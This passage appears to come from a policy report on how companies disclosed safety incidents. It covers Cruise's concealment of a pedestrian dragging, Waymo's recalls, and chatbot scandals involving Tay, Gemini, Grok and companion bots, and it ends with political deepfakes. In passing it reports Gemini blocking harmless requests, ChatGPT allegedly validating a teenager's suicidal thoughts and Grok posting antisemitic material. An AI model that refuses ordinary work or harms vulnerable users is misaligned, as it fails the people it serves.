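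Senior leaders, including Vogt, met at 6:45 and considered correcting the public statement, but left it unchanged. One person recalled their reasoning was that Cruise would lose credibility if it edited a statement it had already agreed on. An employee wrote that the leaders were leaning towards not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner".

Communications staff therefore kept giving reporters the "complete stop" line well into the afternoon, and outlets including CNBC and ABC News published it. The staff also showed reporters a video that ended at the moment of impact. *Forbes* reported the dragging on October 6, after hearing about it from Aaron Peskin, president of the city's Board of Supervisors. Cruise deleted the line from its talking points a week later.

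### What Cruise told officials

Cruise staff planned to play the 45-second video to officials and answer any questions. Several of them described this approach by saying the video "speaks for itself". The table gives Quinn Emanuel's account of how it worked on October 3.

| Officials | What they saw | Did anyone discuss the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | The full video, with connection problems | No |
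| NHTSA | A video that kept cutting out, then a full copy by 1:40 p.m. | No |
| DMV and highway patrol | Disputed, with connection problems | No |
| CPUC, by phone | Nothing (Cruise says it offered the video, but the CPUC's analyst denies it) | No |
| City transport, police and fire departments | The full video, several times | Yes, after officials asked |

Cruise's silence about the dragging at the NHTSA briefing is the hardest to excuse. According to notes from a preparatory meeting, a Cruise lawyer considered the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", and the team drafted an answer in case NHTSA asked about it. At the briefing, Wood tried to play the video over a faulty home internet connection. At least two attendees recalled that he paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. NHTSA didn't ask about the dragging, and nobody from Cruise brought it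 up. Another Cruise lawyer wrote afterwards that the meeting had gone "as well as it could", but noted that the video had cut out before the car moved again.

DMV officials later insisted they had not seen the end of the video. A forensic check of Wood's computer could not show which version he had played. Some employees recalled a colleague's relief that the DMV had not noticed the dragging, and one remembered hearing "we dodged a bullet".

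Cruise's government affairs staff showed the video at the last briefing of the day, at 3:30 p.m., even though they regarded the city's transport agency as an opponent and had worried that it would leak the video. This time the connection worked, and officials watched it as many as half a dozen times. They asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise's staff confirmed that it was. Two of the four Cruise employees present had never seen the full video, and one compared the moment the car moved again to a "jolt of lightning".

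### The reports to NHTSA

Cruise also had to report the crash in writing under the federal order, which asked for details from before, during and after it. A paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging drafted the first report. He sent it for approval to colleagues, including two lawyers who had taken part in the NHTSA briefing that morning. The draft said the Nissan had "launched" the woman in front of the Cruise car. The final version said "deflected" instead, and did not mention the dragging.

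Before the ten-day report was due, the paralegal asked colleagues for any news about the incident, especially the woman's condition. One replied that there was none, referring only to her condition. The paralegal thought the reply covered the whole incident and told NHTSA there were no updates. No lawyer appears to have checked the report. Cruise finally reported on November 3, at GM's urging, that its car had pulled the woman forward.

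The current rules might not have prevented this. They would have given Cruise five days instead of one to file its first report, but its leaders knew about the dragging within nine hours. A full narrative would have informed NHTSA, though Cruise could still have asked the agency to keep it from the public.

### The penalties

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. It said that the cars might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved and that Cruise had failed to disclose the second movement, which the DMV had learned of from another government agency. Cruise then stopped its driverless cars nationwide and recalled 950 of them to change the software. Vogt resigned, other senior managers left, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff.

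Cruise later agreed to pay $112,500 to settle the CPUC's complaint that it had left out material facts. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete crash reports. That November, under a deferred prosecution agreement, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. These penalties for the omission totaled about $2.1 million, compared with the more than $10 billion GM had put into Cruise.

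Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines did, but it is not clear how much of this was due to the omission. The DMV also had a safety reason for the suspension, so Cruise might have lost its permits for a while even if it had been candid. When GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, it cited the cost of expansion and growing competition.

### Was hostility the cause or the excuse?

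Cruise's executives had some reason to feel under attack. The company counted 165 pieces of press coverage and more than 2,500 mentions on social media, its biggest spike for any incident, and the early stories were wrong about who had hit the woman first. Hostile coverage probably explains much of how Cruise treated reporters. It had settled on a story about the Nissan, and when the dragging came to light, its head of communications, Aaron McLear, advised against an update that might prompt another round of coverage, arguing that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press".

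Hostility explains the silence towards regulators much less well. NHTSA's officials had thanked Cruise for contacting them so quickly. Playing a video and waiting for questions was already Cruise's normal practice. Bad press does not explain why a paralegal was responsible for federal reports, or why the chief legal officer, by his own account, attended the DMV briefing without knowing about the dragging. If fear of hostile officials had kept Cruise quiet, its staff should have been most guarded with the city's transport agency, yet they discussed the dragging openly only in their briefing to that agency.

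Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. The firm concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It thought Cruise was unlikely to be hiding the dragging from the DMV, because Cruise sent NHTSA the full video and played it to the city on the same day.

That argument is sensible, but Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM, and a finding of incompetence suited them better than one of deceit. The firm did not interview any regulators and could not speak to some employees Cruise had laid off. Its conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the criminal settlement ten months later, at least for Cruise's written report. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, notes that the investigators quoted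 Cruise's internal discussions at length but revealed nothing about GM's. He also argues that Cruise misled the public, at some point intentionally. The 6:45 meeting supports his argument, because the leaders there knew about the dragging and chose not to correct the statement.

The most likely explanation is that hostile coverage made Cruise concentrate on the Nissan's role, and that its managers were too disorganized to make sure regulators heard the rest of what happened. Other companies will also face hostile coverage, so the disorganization is the more useful problem to fix. Cruise could probably have fixed it by putting one well-informed person in charge of every briefing.

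Cruise's behavior also fits the simple disclosure model poorly. Once Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video and shown it to the city, the dragging was almost certain to come out. Silence could delay that by a few days at most, so a company that weighed the consequences would have told the DMV that afternoon.

### Waymo's record up to December 2026

Waymo became the largest American robotaxi company after Cruise's collapse, and by November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week. In any dispute, it relies mainly on its crash data. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (*Fortune*, "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...", November 2026).

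Waymo did this analysis itself, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable. But the sample and the difference are both large, so it is reasonable to think that Waymo's cars injure people less often than human drivers do. The average can still hide a particular situation that the software handles badly.

In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because their software could not reliably recognize construction zones and closed ramps on freeways. Cars had driven into closed areas in San Francisco and Phoenix. A spokesperson said the company had "identified an area of improvement", according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026).

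On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, a spokesperson for California's DMV said (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). A widely shared video also showed a Waymo car trying to get past police who were holding back traffic. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driving there an "imminent hazard" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). KQED reported that the restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

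Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, although the order applied only in California. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Days later it filed two more recalls, one for cars entering closed freeway lanes and one for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). By the end of November Waymo still had no remedy for the closed lanes. Evidently, the June fix either was too narrow or did not work.

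Waymo's response looks much better than Cruise's, but its position was also easier. Waymo says nobody crashed or got hurt in the closed lanes, so it had less to admit. It could hardly have hidden the incidents, because they happened in front of police, road crews and other drivers. The federal order did not require Waymo to report the incidents as crashes, because the cars hit nothing. California imposed the immediate restriction, while NHTSA received the recalls.

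This matters for the national argument about who should regulate robotaxis. NHTSA wants federal rules to replace what it calls an "onerous patchwork" of state laws, which would leave companies with fewer conflicting requirements. But if federal rules also displaced California's permits, the state might lose the power it used in November.

Local arguments have had less to do with injury rates. In October 2025 a Waymo car killed KitKat, a popular shop cat in San Francisco's Mission District. In response, Jackie Fielder, a member of the Board of Supervisors, called for letting county voters decide whether driverless cars could operate there. The Teamsters union, many of whose members drive for a living, supported her. The cat's death gave them a chance to raise concerns about jobs and about who gets to decide, which a lower crash rate does not resolve.

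### What rivals learned from Cruise

Any robotaxi company could have learned the basic engineering lesson by November 2023, when Cruise explained in its recall notice that its cars might try to pull over after hitting a person low on the ground, instead of staying where they were. The details were harder to get. Cruise published an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, but Smith complains that the company blacked out many paragraphs and figures, and even the number of cameras on the car. Cruise may have had trade secrets to protect, but the redactions made it harder for other companies to check their own software for the same weakness.

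A later incident suggests that at least one rival had not fully solved the problem. In May 2025 an electric scooter hit a robotaxi from Zoox, an Amazon company, at a San Francisco junction. The rider fell right beside the car, which began to move again and completed its turn before stopping. It did not touch the rider, who had only minor injuries. Zoox recalled 270 vehicles to improve how they track people close to them.

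Zoox did seem to have learned how to disclose an incident. Within about two weeks, it told the public that its car had moved after the collision, the same detail that Cruise had left out. In February 2024, less than four months after the DMV suspended Cruise, Waymo filed its first recall because two of its cars had hit the same badly towed pickup truck in Phoenix. Both companies may have been more open because they had less to admit, and Waymo's growing fleet would have led to recalls eventually. Still, Cruise's punishment was public and easy to understand, while much of the engineering analysis was blacked out.

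## Chatbot scandals and the argument over political bias, 2016 to 2026

A company can rarely hide a chatbot's offensive answer, because users post screenshots of it within minutes. It can more easily hide the cause, because outsiders can't see the training data, the company's instructions to the model or the record of who changed those instructions. In the disclosure model, the exposure probability is close to one for the answer and much lower for the cause. Politicians therefore argue about chatbot scandals with very little evidence of what caused them.

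### Tay

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016. It imitated the style of a young American and adapted to what people wrote to it. Within a day users had got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, in some cases by telling it to repeat their words, and Microsoft took it offline.

Microsoft apologized and said a coordinated attack had exploited a weakness it had overlooked, but it did not describe the weakness in detail. Neither American party made much of the episode, which the press mostly covered as a story of internet trolls and a careless company. Microsoft's next English-language chatbot, Zo, avoided politics and religion. That made a repeat less likely but taught other developers little about building a chatbot that could discuss those subjects safely.

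### Google's explanation of the Gemini images

In early February 2024 Google let its Gemini app create pictures of people. Within three weeks users were sharing its pictures of American Founding Fathers as Black, Latino and Native American men. Others complained that it would not produce pictures of white people. Google turned the feature off on February 22.

The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that Google had made two errors in tuning the feature. It had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because users all over the world ask for pictures of football players or someone walking a dog without specifying who, but it had made no exception for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those about a particular historical setting. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended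 and blocked harmless requests that it misclassified as sensitive.

The first error was an overcorrection of a real problem. Without any correction, an image generator may show nearly all professionals as white. Axios explained that companies were adding patchy fixes to finished models because retraining them would take months and cost a lot.

Google published this account a day after the pause, and it is more specific than Microsoft's account of Tay. Any competitor could have learned from it to test requests for historical images before release. But Raghavan did not explain how the tuning worked, whether Google had tried such requests itself, or who had approved the launch. Many outsiders suspected that the app was adding words about ethnicity to users' requests before passing them to the image model, and Raghavan's post did not settle the question. In August 2024, Google began to let users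 generate pictures of people again, starting with paying users and using a newer image model.

### How the images became federal policy

By then the images had taken on a political meaning that fixing the tool could not change. David Sacks, a technology investor who later became President Trump's chief AI adviser, said Gemini could not give accurate answers because Google had "so programmed" it with diversity and inclusion. *Trump's 'AI Action Plan' to mix tech industry wishlist with culture war* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2025) describes how Elon Musk, the investor Marc Andreessen, JD Vance and Republican lawmakers used the "Black George Washington" as a parable, although Google had quickly fixed the tool. The New York Sun's *After a Campaign Against DEI, Trump Administration and Allies Turn Their Attention* quotes Vance, by then vice president, complaining about the pictures a year later.

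Musk also had a commercial reason to keep the story in the news, since his company xAI competes with Google. According to Axios, he led an effort to redefine "AI safety" as the removal of guardrails against racist and other offensive output.

The charge then widened from one faulty product to technology companies' efforts to reduce bias and harmful outputs. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 technology companies asking for their communications with the Biden administration about moderating or suppressing content, according to Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The Star's *Tech industry tried reducing AI's pervasive bias* (2025) describes the requests as subpoenas to 15 companies about past efforts to "advance equity" and to curb "harmful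 and biased outputs". The Commerce Department meanwhile deleted mentions of AI fairness, safety and "responsible AI" from an appeal for collaborators, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Industry Tried Reducing AI Bias* (2025).

Some of that work had little to do with ideology. Google had asked Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist who developed a scale of skin tones, to help make its AI products more inclusive. A camera that can't detect a dark-skinned face has an ordinary defect, and the engineers who fix it have to write down which groups it fails for. If congressional investigators may later ask for those documents as evidence of "woke" design, engineers have a reason to write less down, though nobody seems to have measured whether they do.

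On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an executive order on political bias in AI. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," he said, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025). The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), lets federal agencies buy only large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be historically accurate and to admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers to intentionally encode partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

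Trump's first example in the order was a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings. He wrote that "another AI model" had refused to celebrate the achievements of white people, but Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* shows that people had made the same complaint about Gemini in 2024. Two of the order's three examples may therefore come from the same product in the same month.

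Ed Markey, a Democratic senator, wrote to the heads of several AI companies the same day and urged them to fight the order. Markey (2025) called it an unconstitutional attempt to use federal contracts to control private speech, and called the claim of bias "factually baseless". "Baseless" goes too far, because *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) cites three studies in which chatbots' answers on American political issues tended to lean left. Those studies support a complaint about chatbots' answers to political questions, but they don't show that anyone intended the lean or explain why Gemini drew the Founding Fathers inaccurately.

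### Whether the order addressed Google's fault

The neutrality principle forbids intentional bias, so it mostly did not address the cause of Google's historical errors. Google did intend to show a range of people, so Trump was right that a diversity goal played a part, but the errors came from failing to limit where that goal applied. A developer could sincerely avoid partisan judgments and still release a product with the same fault.

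The truth-seeking principle comes closer to covering Gemini's pictures, because it requires historical accuracy. But the order applies to models that produce natural language, and the pictures came from a separate image model, Imagen 2. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued detailed guidance on the order that December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025) tells agencies to use the guidance for image tools only "where practicable".

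Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a document summarizing the model, user guides, and a way for users to send complaints. They may also ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests.

| Google's fault | A test that could catch it | What the federal rules require |
|---|---|---|
| A range of people in historical scenes | Ask for specific historical groups and check the pictures | Historical accuracy from text models, with image tools covered "where practicable" |
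| Blocking harmless requests | Send the same request about different groups and compare the results | No specific test, though agencies may ask for bias evaluations |

The order also covers only what the government buys, whereas Gemini's fault appeared in a consumer app. Google had switched the feature off 17 months before the order, and Trump did not claim to be fixing that fault. The order is easier to defend as a purchasing rule, since agencies have good reason to want accurate software, and it tells officials to be hesitant about regulating private products. But it's a poor example of learning from a safety incident, because it treated the incident as proof of a motive and required no test that would have prevented it.

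Vendors can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot before any user types. Disclosure would be useful if the published prompt were always the one in use.

### Grok and the missing instruction

xAI had already shown why that can't be assumed. Its chatbot, Grok, answers questions on Musk's social network, X. On May 14, 2025, it began adding claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to answers on unrelated subjects, including a picture of a dog and a baseball player's performance. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt early that morning, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

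xAI promised to publish its system prompts, require a review before employees could change them, and have staff watch for bad answers around the clock, Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported. According to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, the company did not reveal who had made the change or exactly what they had done. In February xAI had given a similar explanation for a prompt that shielded Musk and Trump from accusations of spreading misinformation, blaming an employee who had come from OpenAI.

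Published prompts reveal only part of what controls a chatbot. In tests that April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder inferred that xAI might be using other methods, such as further training. The xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for openness about those methods too.

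The next failure followed a change that xAI made deliberately and publicly. Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media". According to PolitiFact, over the July 4 weekend the company told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Fortune (2025) noted that these claims had to be substantiated. On July 8 Grok produced antisemitic posts, some of them praising Adolf Hitler.

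xAI removed the posts and apologized. It blamed an update that for about 16 hours had fed Grok outdated instructions and made it echo extremist posts by X users. Among the lines it blamed was one telling Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". When the programmer Simon Willison looked for that line in the prompts xAI had published since May, it was not there. xAI was updating the public collection by hand, and Willison recommended automating it. Within two months of xAI's promise, then, outsiders could not use the published record to check its account of a serious incident.

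xAI was more informative about two faults in Grok 4, a new model it released that week. Willison (2025) quotes its explanation. When a user asked for Grok's surname, the model searched the web and found a viral joke in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". When a user asked for its opinion, it searched for what Musk or xAI thought. xAI published the new prompt lines meant to stop this. Any developer whose chatbot searches the web could use that account, which also shows how coverage of one failure can cause the next.

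The *New York Times* tested how far the prompt changes had shifted Grok's politics. By July 11, xAI's updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*. Its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. Changing a few lines of a prompt can evidently shift a chatbot's politics quickly but not completely.

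Markey accused Republicans of ignoring Grok while attacking its competitors. His evidence was weak because he relied on a May post in which Grok wrote that xAI had tried to train it to appeal to the right, and chatbots are unreliable sources on their own training. The Hitler posts, two weeks old when Markey wrote, would have been stronger evidence.

The administration's conduct supports him more. In the same month as those posts, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Google and two other AI companies. In September xAI agreed to supply Grok to federal agencies for 18 months at 42 cents per agency. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, writes that Grok was still available on a Pentagon platform used by more than three million people. Hickok's organization was a party to the dispute, having joined others in warning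 that buying Grok violated Trump's order.

The budget office's guidance makes such a challenge difficult. Agencies have to add the new terms to an existing contract only "to the extent practicable", but must do so before extending it. Hickok objects that complaints about bad answers go to the vendor, which has a conflict of interest. Agencies must also give their staff a way to report such answers, but the guidance does not require anyone to publish the reports or share them with other agencies. Other agencies could therefore remain unaware of a fault that one has found.

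### The sexualized images of early 2026

Around the new year, X users discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly. The main failure seems to have been xAI's decision to let anyone alter a stranger's photograph while doing too little to filter the requests. The company first limited the feature on X to paying users, then announced in mid-January that it had blocked edits showing real people in revealing clothing. It published much less about the cause than it had after the antisemitic posts.

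Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation on January 12, and the European Commission followed on January 26. The Commission examined whether X had assessed the risks before adding Grok's features to its network, as EU law requires of large platforms. Unlike screenshots, the documents the Commission can demand could show how xAI decided to add them.

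American officials had no equivalent federal law, so their response was more scattered. California's attorney general began an investigation. The Senate unanimously passed a bill that would let victims sue over sexual deepfakes. Ted Cruz, a Republican who had sponsored an earlier law against such images, called many of the posts unacceptable. But when British ministers raised the possibility of blocking X, some Republicans treated this as an attack on free speech, and one congresswoman threatened sanctions. The same week, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would operate on Pentagon networks.

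Americans of both parties condemned the images, and disagreement began when the debate turned to whether a foreign regulator could restrict an American platform. In Europe, the Commission could treat the scandal as a matter of one company's compliance, though it still had to deal with American threats of retaliation.

### Chatbots and teenagers

Harms to teenagers produced broader agreement. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide. She alleged that one of its chatbots had drawn him into an emotional and sexualized relationship. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who had died at 16, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

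OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long conversations. The admission is valuable because a developer who tests only single questions would miss the fault. In court, however, the company denied causing the death and argued that Raine had broken its terms of use. A company facing a lawsuit may explain a general weakness but still contest its role in a particular case, even though particular cases usually provide the detail.

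In August 2025 Reuters obtained a document containing Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which allowed them to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages mistaken and removed them, but only after a reporter asked, so this was forced disclosure.

These cases were part of a larger group. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) lists six incidents that the AI Incident Database recorded in a single quarter, in which families or legal complaints described chatbot conversations preceding deaths or serious harm. Atherton cautions that it has not always been established that the chatbot caused the harm. OpenAI estimated that 0.05 percent of ChatGPT messages showed signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that recent updates had cut rule-breaking answers by 65 to 80 percent across several areas of mental health.

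Atherton objects that such figures present the harm as a rare error, when the danger may come from the design of a product that simulates care and keeps people talking. A lower rate of bad answers would not rule out that danger, because an isolated teenager could become dependent on a chatbot even if all its messages follow the rules.

Politicians from both parties responded quickly. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation of Meta the day after the Reuters story. Forty-four attorneys general wrote to AI companies that month. In September the Federal Trade Commission, under Republican leadership, ordered seven companies to explain how they tested and monitored companion chatbots. Hawley then chaired a hearing at which Garcia and Raine's father testified, and in October he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

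The companies changed their products too. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September, and in November Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others. As with Uber's settlement after the Tempe crash, the settlements spared the families a trial but meant no jury would test the evidence.

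### Why these cases divided the parties less

Severity alone can't explain the difference in political response. The deaths were more serious than an inaccurate image of George Washington, but school shootings also kill children, and they divide the parties sharply.

The partisan triggers that Jacobson and colleagues found in state legislatures explain more. Parents and senators defined the problem as a company endangering children, whereas the argument about Gemini was over whether companies should correct for racial bias at all. The witnesses were bereaved parents, not investors and activists whom each party already associated with the other side. The parties had also cooperated on child protection before, as when the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in 2024.

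That bill also shows the limits of the agreement. It stalled in the House, where some members feared that its duties on platforms would lead to censorship. The choice of policy tool, Jacobson and colleagues' other trigger, could also split the coalition on chatbots. Few people object to parental controls, but a ban on companion chatbots for minors requires companies to check every user's age, which worries privacy advocates in both parties.

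Broad bipartisan agreement seems to have helped people learn about safety here. Regulators asked how companies tested their products, and OpenAI described a fault that others could check for. But the pressure also came from grieving families and the prospect of damages, so these cases can't show how much the agreement contributed.

### What the public thinks, and what a charge of bias does

Ordinary Americans are less divided about AI than one might expect from the argument over "woke" chatbots. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. More Republicans (54 percent) than Democrats (36 percent) had at least some trust in the United States to regulate it effectively. That gap may partly reflect which party held the White House.

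Republicans also disagree with one another. An order to create a government testing regime for advanced AI divided the party's donors and advisers in the technology industry from much of its base. Trump postponed the order indefinitely in May 2026, when executives were already travelling to Washington for the signing. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had lobbied against it, although many of Trump's supporters favored regulation.

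People were still forming opinions about chatbots' politics when DiGiuseppe and Robison ran their experiment in December 2025 and January 2026. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, for instance that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control is beneficial. Each person had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which tried to change their mind. Beforehand, some read nothing about bias, some read that AI can be biased and that developers try to correct it, and the rest read that ChatGPT's training data favored the opposing party. Half of this last group got a stronger warning that included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi, whichever the person was more likely to oppose.

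Without a warning, people's agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 4. After the stronger warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28 percent less (95 percent confidence interval, 16 to 40 percent). The milder partisan warning reduced persuasion by 23 percent. The share of people who completely reversed their view was 34.4 percent without a warning and 22.1 percent after the stronger one.

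Among people who saw no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. But the warnings raised that suspicion in both parties, and their effects on Republicans and Democrats did not differ by a statistically significant amount. People who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more.

The experiment concerned economics and an older model, GPT-4.1, so it does not directly show how people judge a company's account of its own failure. If people are similarly suspicious of such accounts, a company with a partisan reputation would persuade fewer of them even when its explanation was accurate, and would gain less from publishing one. Raghavan's explanation that two tuning errors were responsible may have persuaded fewer people for this reason, since many of Google's critics had already decided on the cause by the time he gave it.

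## Political deepfakes, 2018 to 2026

A deepfake is a realistic picture, video or audio recording made or altered with AI to show something that never happened. Software that produces a political deepfake has usually done what its user wanted, whereas a robotaxi that drags a pedestrian has failed, and its maker can look for the fault. The user may be a campaign or a government office, and outsiders may never learn whose software it was. The incident is political from the start, because posting the fake is a political act.

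Just culture is little help here, because most of the people responsible did not make an honest mistake. Tool makers, platforms and election officials can still learn how to spot fakes, slow their spread and correct them, but they have less reason to if people disagree about whether a fake did any harm.

### The slowed Pelosi video

One of the best-known early cases was a video edited without AI. In May 2019 someone slowed footage of Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, to about three-quarters speed and adjusted the pitch of her voice, so that she seemed to slur her words. One copy on Facebook drew more than two million views within days. Rudy Giuliani, President Trump's lawyer, shared the video and later deleted his post.

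YouTube removed the video. Facebook left it up, attached fact-checks and showed it to fewer people, explaining that it did not require users' posts to be true. Mark Zuckerberg later admitted that the company had been slow, and that the video had spread further than Facebook's policies should have allowed before fact-checkers rated it false. Facebook could fix that delay without taking a side on Pelosi.

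In January 2020 Facebook banned videos that had been manipulated with AI and made people appear to say words they had not said. The Pelosi video, Facebook's most famous case, was not made with AI and did not put new words in her mouth, and Facebook confirmed that it would leave the video up. Twitter's rule, announced a month later, covered deceptive editing by any method.

### The Biden robocall

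On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a phone call in a voice like President Biden's. The call used his catchphrase "What a bunch of malarkey" and, prosecutors alleged, suggested that people who voted in the primary could not vote in November (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). Fortune (2024) reported that the calls appeared to come from the personal number of Kathy Sullivan, a former state Democratic chair who was helping to run a campaign for Biden.

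Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's Democratic rival Dean Phillips, admitted arranging the calls and said he had wanted to warn people about AI. He had paid a magician $150 to make the recording with software from the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, which suspended the account responsible.

Neither party had much reason to defend the calls, and officials acted fast. The state's attorney general warned voters the next day. Within three weeks the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, ruled that existing limits on robocalls covered AI voices.

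Punishing the people involved was harder. Lingo Telecom, which had transmitted the calls, at first insisted that it had followed all the rules, but later agreed to pay $1 million, half of what the FCC had sought (WBUR, 2024). The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024, but a jury acquitted him of every state charge in June 2025 (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025). He had argued that the primary was a meaningless poll because the national party had not approved it, and that he had not impersonated a candidate because Biden was not on the ballot. Because these circumstances were unusual, the acquittal is weak evidence of how a jury would treat a cloned voice in an ordinary election.

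The most useful lesson was about caller ID. Lingo had vouched for Sullivan's number without checking that the caller had a right to use it, and its settlement required stricter checks. Any phone company could adopt the same checks, and they would work against human impersonators too. The FCC also based Kramer's fine on the false number rather than the imitation of Biden's voice.

### The Harris parody and California's laws

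In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a mock campaign advertisement in which a cloned voice of Vice President Kamala Harris, then running for president, called herself "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled it a parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X without the label.

California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, said such videos should be illegal. When he signed AB 2839 that September, he presented it as a response to the Harris video. But the Los Angeles Times (2024) pointed out that a legislator had introduced the bill in February, months before the video appeared. Linking the two got the bill more attention but also made a general rule about elections look like an attempt to punish one joke.

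AB 2839 applied to people who distributed deceptive material about candidates within 120 days of an election. Anyone who saw the material could sue, according to Engadget's *Judge blocks new California law barring distribution of election-related AI deepfakes*. Satirists could avoid liability by adding a label. A companion law, AB 2655, required large online platforms to act on complaints about such material.

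Kohls sued, and in October 2024 a federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of AB 2839. According to the Associated Press (2024), Mendez accepted that deepfakes pose significant risks but called most of the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel". The law required the label to be as large as the biggest text in the video, so in Kohls's case it would have filled the screen.

In August 2025 Mendez struck down both laws, for different reasons. He found that AB 2839 discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker (Daily Journal, *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional*, 2025) and that California had less restrictive ways to protect its elections (Bloomberg Law, *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’*, 2025). He struck down AB 2655 under a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Legal Newsline notes that this ruling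 did not decide the free speech arguments and covered only the platforms X and Rumble. The ruling therefore leaves open whether a narrower removal law would violate the right to free speech.

Legislators at least learned that they need to draft such laws more narrowly. A ban on fakes that give voters the wrong polling date, for instance, would be easier to defend, because a court can check the date. But the case did little to show whether the Harris video had deceived anyone. Newsom treated it as a fraud and Kohls as an obvious joke, and both could have been partly right, since some people saw Musk's copy, which lacked the label. A survey of viewers could have tested this, but the outcome of the lawsuit depended on the wording of the law.

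### A removal law that both parties supported

While California was defending its laws, Congress passed one against a different kind of deepfake. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them on request. Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, sponsored it in the Senate, which passed it unanimously. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2 in April 2025, and Trump signed it in May.

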